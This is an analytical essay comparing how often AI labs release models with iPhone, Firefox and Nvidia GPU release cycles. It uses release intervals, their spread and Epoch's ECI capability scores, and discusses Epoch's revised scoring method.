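In June 2025, Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told CNN that AI models were "launching far, far faster than once a year". CNN contrasted them with phones, which Apple and Samsung release once or twice a year.

The claim is better supported now than when he made it. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Apple launched its main iPhones twice, while OpenAI released nine models in its main GPT line and Anthropic released seven Opus models.

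AI labs also release models this often despite very high costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about what Intel expected to pay for one of its Ohio chip factories. Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in those three months. Some of the money went to answering users' requests rather than developing models. Still, the labs spend on a scale similar to chipmakers while releasing products at intervals closer to those of browser makers.

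AI models are delivered online, so browsers are arguably a better comparison than phones. A lab doesn't need to stock shops with a new model or wait for mobile networks to test it, and most customers can switch to it without buying anything. Browser makers have the same advantages and release a new version every two weeks, more often than AI labs release new models.

Online delivery makes short intervals possible, but it doesn't explain why labs choose them. CNN pointed out that Apple's iOS and Google's Android get major updates only once a year, and those are delivered online too. Browsers are an imperfect comparison because a new version doesn't need a long training run on expensive chips. AI models are delivered like browsers but developed more like chips, so it makes sense to compare them with both.

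### Four industries in one table

The table covers all four measures of release pace. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the intervals as a percentage of their average. It shows how far the intervals typically lie from that average.

| Product line | Average interval | How it has changed | Spread | Gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox versions | 14 days | 425 days before Firefox 4 | 0% | no common measure |
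| iPhone, main models | 365 days | steady since 2012 | 4% | graphics up to 40% faster (2026) |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | about a year | about two years before 2024 | – | 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast |
| Nvidia architectures | 23 months | 36 months before Ampere | 5% | 5 times as fast (Blackwell to Rubin) |
| OpenAI, main GPT line | 58 days | no steady change | 42% | about 2 ECI points |
| Anthropic, Opus | 70 days | from 86 days to 57 | 31% | about 3 ECI points |
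| Three AI labs, whole-number versions | 383 days | too few to tell | – | 16 to 19 ECI points |

OpenAI releases a model about six times as often as Apple releases its main iPhones, and about a quarter as often as Mozilla releases Firefox. Anthropic's 70-day interval between releases is five times Firefox's and about a fifth of the iPhone's. In terms of ratios, AI's release pace is therefore almost exactly halfway between those of browsers and phones.

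Before September 2026, when Chrome and Firefox still took four weeks per version, AI's release pace was closer to that of browsers. Two of OpenAI's eight intervals between releases were also exactly four weeks.

### Counting only new base models

Most of the AI models released in quick succession are point releases, which update an existing model. A new GPU architecture is more like a new base model than an update, so a fair comparison with chips should count only models with a new base. Labs rarely say which models have one.

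GPT-6 Astra is one of the clearer cases of a new base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it "a new generation of intelligence" and credits years of research, including work on pre-training. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, described it as "lightly looped" and as OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's data-centre programme. A looped network runs some of its layers more than once, and a lab would normally train a new base model to add looping. Gemini 4 is also a new base model, because Google was still pre-training it in July 2026.

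These two models come from different labs, so they can't be used to measure the interval between one lab's successive base models. Epoch's table can't be used for this either. It separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models, but it doesn't show which models share a base.

Whole-number versions are the nearest substitute for generations of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took 383 days on average to go from one whole-number version to the next. By this measure, AI generations arrive about as often as new iPhones and nearly twice as often as new Nvidia architectures.

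That result could easily be wrong in either direction. If each lab also released one new base model under a point number, the average interval would halve to about 190 days, and AI generations would come out much more often than new phones. If every second whole-number version reused an old base, the average would double to about 25 months, slightly longer than Nvidia's.

The size of a capability gain doesn't show whether a release has a new base model either. On Epoch AI's scores, Claude Opus gained 3.9 points when it moved to a new whole number, from version 4.8 to 5. That was less than it gained in two earlier point releases, from 4.1 to 4.5 (5.5 points) and from 4.5 to 4.6 (5 points).

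Outsiders have tried to infer from models' dates which ones share a base. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) examines METR's chart of Anthropic models, some of them unreleased. Two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, so dprkay inferred that they were different versions of the same pre-trained model. dprkay also assumed that another was a Mythos model, mostly because of its timing and high score. These guesses may well be right, but using them to measure how often new generations appear would be circular, because they are themselves based on timing.

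The difference between generations and point releases also helps explain why AI can seem both fast and slow. When Etzioni spoke to CNN, labs were releasing updates frequently, but customers were still waiting for OpenAI's GPT-5 and the next major Llama model, which Meta had reportedly delayed.

### How quickly the intervals have shortened

By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average interval between releases fell 75 percent, from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell 66 percent.

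Firefox's interval fell further in less time, from 425 days to 42 within a year. Mozilla has cut it only twice since then, and Google has also cut Chrome's six-week interval only twice. Browser makers have shortened their intervals in occasional large steps, years apart.

The interval between releases looks to have fallen more gradually at AI labs than at Mozilla, but part of the fall also comes from a one-time switch to smaller releases, like the one Mozilla made in 2011. If AI labs keep following Mozilla's pattern, the interval could now stay roughly level for years.

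If Anthropic's release interval keeps halving every year, however, it will reach about one day in 2031. Segreto's projection for OpenAI, whose interval has fallen more slowly, reaches one day in 2033. Google's interval widened in 2026, and on that trend it never reaches one day. Segreto is sceptical of these projections, and a similar projection for Firefox would have failed. Anyone who had expected the tenfold fall in Firefox's interval in 2011 to repeat every year would have predicted a new version every four days by the end of 2012 and every ten hours a year later.

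The change within a single product line is smaller. The average interval between Opus models fell by about a third, and OpenAI's main GPT line has not sped up steadily. On this measure, AI looks unusual compared with the iPhone, whose interval has barely changed since 2012, but not compared with browsers.

### How regular the releases are

AI differs most clearly from the other industries in how irregular its releases are. The standard deviation of a set of n intervals is

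s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1))

where xᵢ is each interval and x̄ is their average. OpenAI's eight intervals since GPT-5 have an average of 58 days and a standard deviation of 24. Without the latest interval, the figures are 56 and 25, so one more release makes little difference.

Firefox's last three release intervals in 2011 were all 42 days. Since the iPhone 5, iPhone release intervals have averaged 365 days with a standard deviation of 13 days, nearly all of which comes from the late launch in 2020 and the short interval after it. Relative to its average interval, OpenAI's schedule has varied more than ten times as much as Apple's.

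OpenAI's releases are still more regular than chance alone would make them. If a firm had the same small chance of releasing a model every day, regardless of when it released the last one, the standard deviation of the gaps between releases would be about equal to their average, a spread of 100 percent. OpenAI's spread is 42 percent and Anthropic's is 31 percent. Both labs have so far avoided very short and very long gaps, as one would expect if every model needs some minimum amount of work. These percentages are rough because there are only seven or eight intervals per lab.

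Irregular gaps fit event pacing, but a rival's launch is only one of the events that could set a release date. A training run may finish early or fail, safety tests may turn up a problem, or a lab may have to wait for enough chips to serve a new model. Any of these would make the gaps uneven even if a lab ignored its rivals. The gaps would also be uneven if a lab planned a release every eight weeks but often missed its date.

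OpenAI doesn't seem to wait until its next model is better by some set amount, at least if the ECI is a fair measure. GPT-5.1 came out after the longest interval, 98 days, and scored 0.4 points lower than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 followed only 28 days later and scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 also came out 28 days after its predecessor, but scored just 0.3 points higher. These differences have a lot of measurement error, but they show no sign that a longer wait led to a larger gain.

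Two companies can launch on the same day because both releases were due, even if one looks like a reaction to the other. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's model came 56 days after its predecessor, close to the lab's average of 58. Anthropic's came after 73 days, against an average of 70. Either company could have moved its launch by a few days to match the other, but both dates are also consistent with the labs' usual release pace.

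Small shifts like that are almost impossible to detect in an irregular schedule. An OpenAI interval would have to be shorter than 10 days or longer than 107 to be more than two standard deviations from the average, and none of the eight is that extreme. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the dates if it released a model a week early, though the same change would have been obvious in Mozilla's schedule in late 2011.

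A rival's recent launch is also weak evidence, because at Segreto's rates for 2026 the other six labs in his count together release two or three models in an average 28-day period.

### How much each release improves

Leo Gebbie, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told CNN in 2025 that AI advances were becoming more incremental and harder to present to customers as significant changes. Epoch's scores can be used to check how large the advances are.

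Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini and ending with Claude Fable 5. They came 53 days apart on average, and the record rose from 136.6 to 162.5, or about 2.2 points per release.

This gain is smaller than the uncertainty in one model's score. Epoch gives a 90 percent interval for every model except GPT-5, whose score is fixed, and the intervals for the other 12 record-setters are 4.7 points wide on average. Claude Fable 5's interval, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the central score of 161.7 for the previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro.

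The old and new leaders' intervals overlap in every one of the 12 steps except the one from o1-mini to o1. Overlap doesn't rule out an improvement. The two models may have taken many of the same tests, so some errors could affect both scores in the same way and largely cancel out when the scores are compared.

Progress is much easier to see over several releases. If a model counts only when its whole interval is above that of the last model counted, five models after o1-mini qualify: o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They came 108 days apart on average, about twice the gap between all record-setters. Tunguz found almost the same spacing between clear steps on a different index.

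Over a full year, the gain is far larger than the uncertainty. Epoch's trend for record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which set its record in March 2023 and kept it for almost a year. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. Reasoning models probably sped up progress, but perhaps by less than the two trends suggest.

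More frequent records have not led to faster progress since then. The table splits the period at GPT-5.

| Period | Average time between records | Average gain per record | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 66 days | 2.7 points | 15 points |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 15 points |

Records came about a third closer together in the second period, but each gain was about a third smaller, so the yearly gain stayed the same. Labs seem to have split the same amount of progress into more releases, much as Mozilla did in 2011. However, each yearly figure could be off by a few points, which could hide a modest change in speed.

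One lab can speed up without changing the industry's trend. The blogger nostalgebraist argued this in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of short posts. By this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it in the lead, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic could therefore be a late version of OpenAI's, caused by the same training methods for reasoning models rather than by AI helping with research.

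Epoch's table supports the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 21 points a year from then to Fable 5. OpenAI held the record for most of the second period, so much of Anthropic's progress was catching up. The scores can't show what caused the faster rise.

The trend seems to have continued after June 2026. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, predicted 165.3 for Astra's release date. OpenAI called Astra a new generation, but it raised the record to almost exactly the level that a steady series of smaller releases would have reached by then.

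Astra was still a larger step than usual for OpenAI. It scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the six models before it in the main GPT line had gained an average of 1.8 points. That fits the idea that new generations improve more than point releases, but one case isn't enough to establish it.

### Why AI's gains don't convert into a chip's

Nvidia's step from Blackwell to Rubin works out to a 2.4-fold increase in computing speed per year, approximately, while the latest iPhone increased graphics speed by a factor of up to 1.4. These figures are multiples of speed, so they can't be compared directly with AI's gain of 14 points a year.

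One chip can be five times as fast as another, but ECI scores can't be compared as ratios because the scale has no true zero. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and says that scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. A 14-point rise from GPT-5's score of 150 is an increase of 9 percent. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, instead of 130 and 150, the same rise would be 28 percent.

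An ECI point also has different effects on different tests. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch puts the difficulty of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, at 145.4, but gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A gain of 2.2 points around that level would raise a model's expected score from 48 to 52 percent on WeirdML and from 44 to 56 percent on ARC-AGI. For a model that starts at 160, the same gain would raise its ARC-AGI score only from about 96 to 97 percent, because there is little left to improve.

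One way around this is to convert ECI points into METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. When Epoch launched the ECI, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the typical record-setting model could handle tasks about 36 percent longer than the previous leader, and a year's progress would multiply the length by seven. But Segreto gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would multiply it by only a little over three in a year. AI's yearly gain would be much larger than Nvidia's at the first rate and fairly similar at the second. Either way, a model that can handle a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful.

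The size of an improvement can depend on the choice of measure, even for a single pair of models, and a seller could accurately advertise whichever figure looked best. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Astra's score was about 11 percent higher, its failure rate was 20 percent lower, and it took 47 percent less time.

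Chips have a milder version of this problem. Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 because computing speed leaves out memory and communication between chips, which also affect how fast a GPU can run AI models. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The change of measure nearly doubled the measured rate of progress. Both figures include the effect of selling more chips, so they don't show how much each GPU improved.

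None of these scales measures how useful a release is to the people who pay for it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can therefore set a record without being ready to replace a person doing the job, just as a faster graphics processor may make no difference to someone who mostly uses a phone for messages.

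### Epoch's change of method

The gains per release above use scores that Epoch calculated before it changed its method on 4 November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It calculates a range of plausible values for each model's ability and reports their average, with an interval that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 still have fixed scores, so the interval for any other model shows its position relative to those two.

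Direct comparisons should help when intervals overlap, because Epoch can estimate the probability that a new model is better than the old leader instead of comparing two separate ranges. Some of the 12 steps might then turn out to be clear improvements, and others might disappear.

Even under the old method, recalculating scores could erase a lead about as large as the average gain from one record-setting model to the next. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1.

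One weakness of the new method is that its formula can't produce a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch treats perfect scores as 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Under the formula, an expected score of 99.9 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 puts a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with about 22 points for a score of 99 percent.

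The effect on a model's overall score should be much smaller than those 11 points, because Epoch combines many benchmarks and requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. But even a tenth of those 11 points would be half the typical gain from one record-setting model to the next. Perfect and near-perfect results are also becoming more common among leading models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer reasoning test, and 100 percent on ExploitBench.
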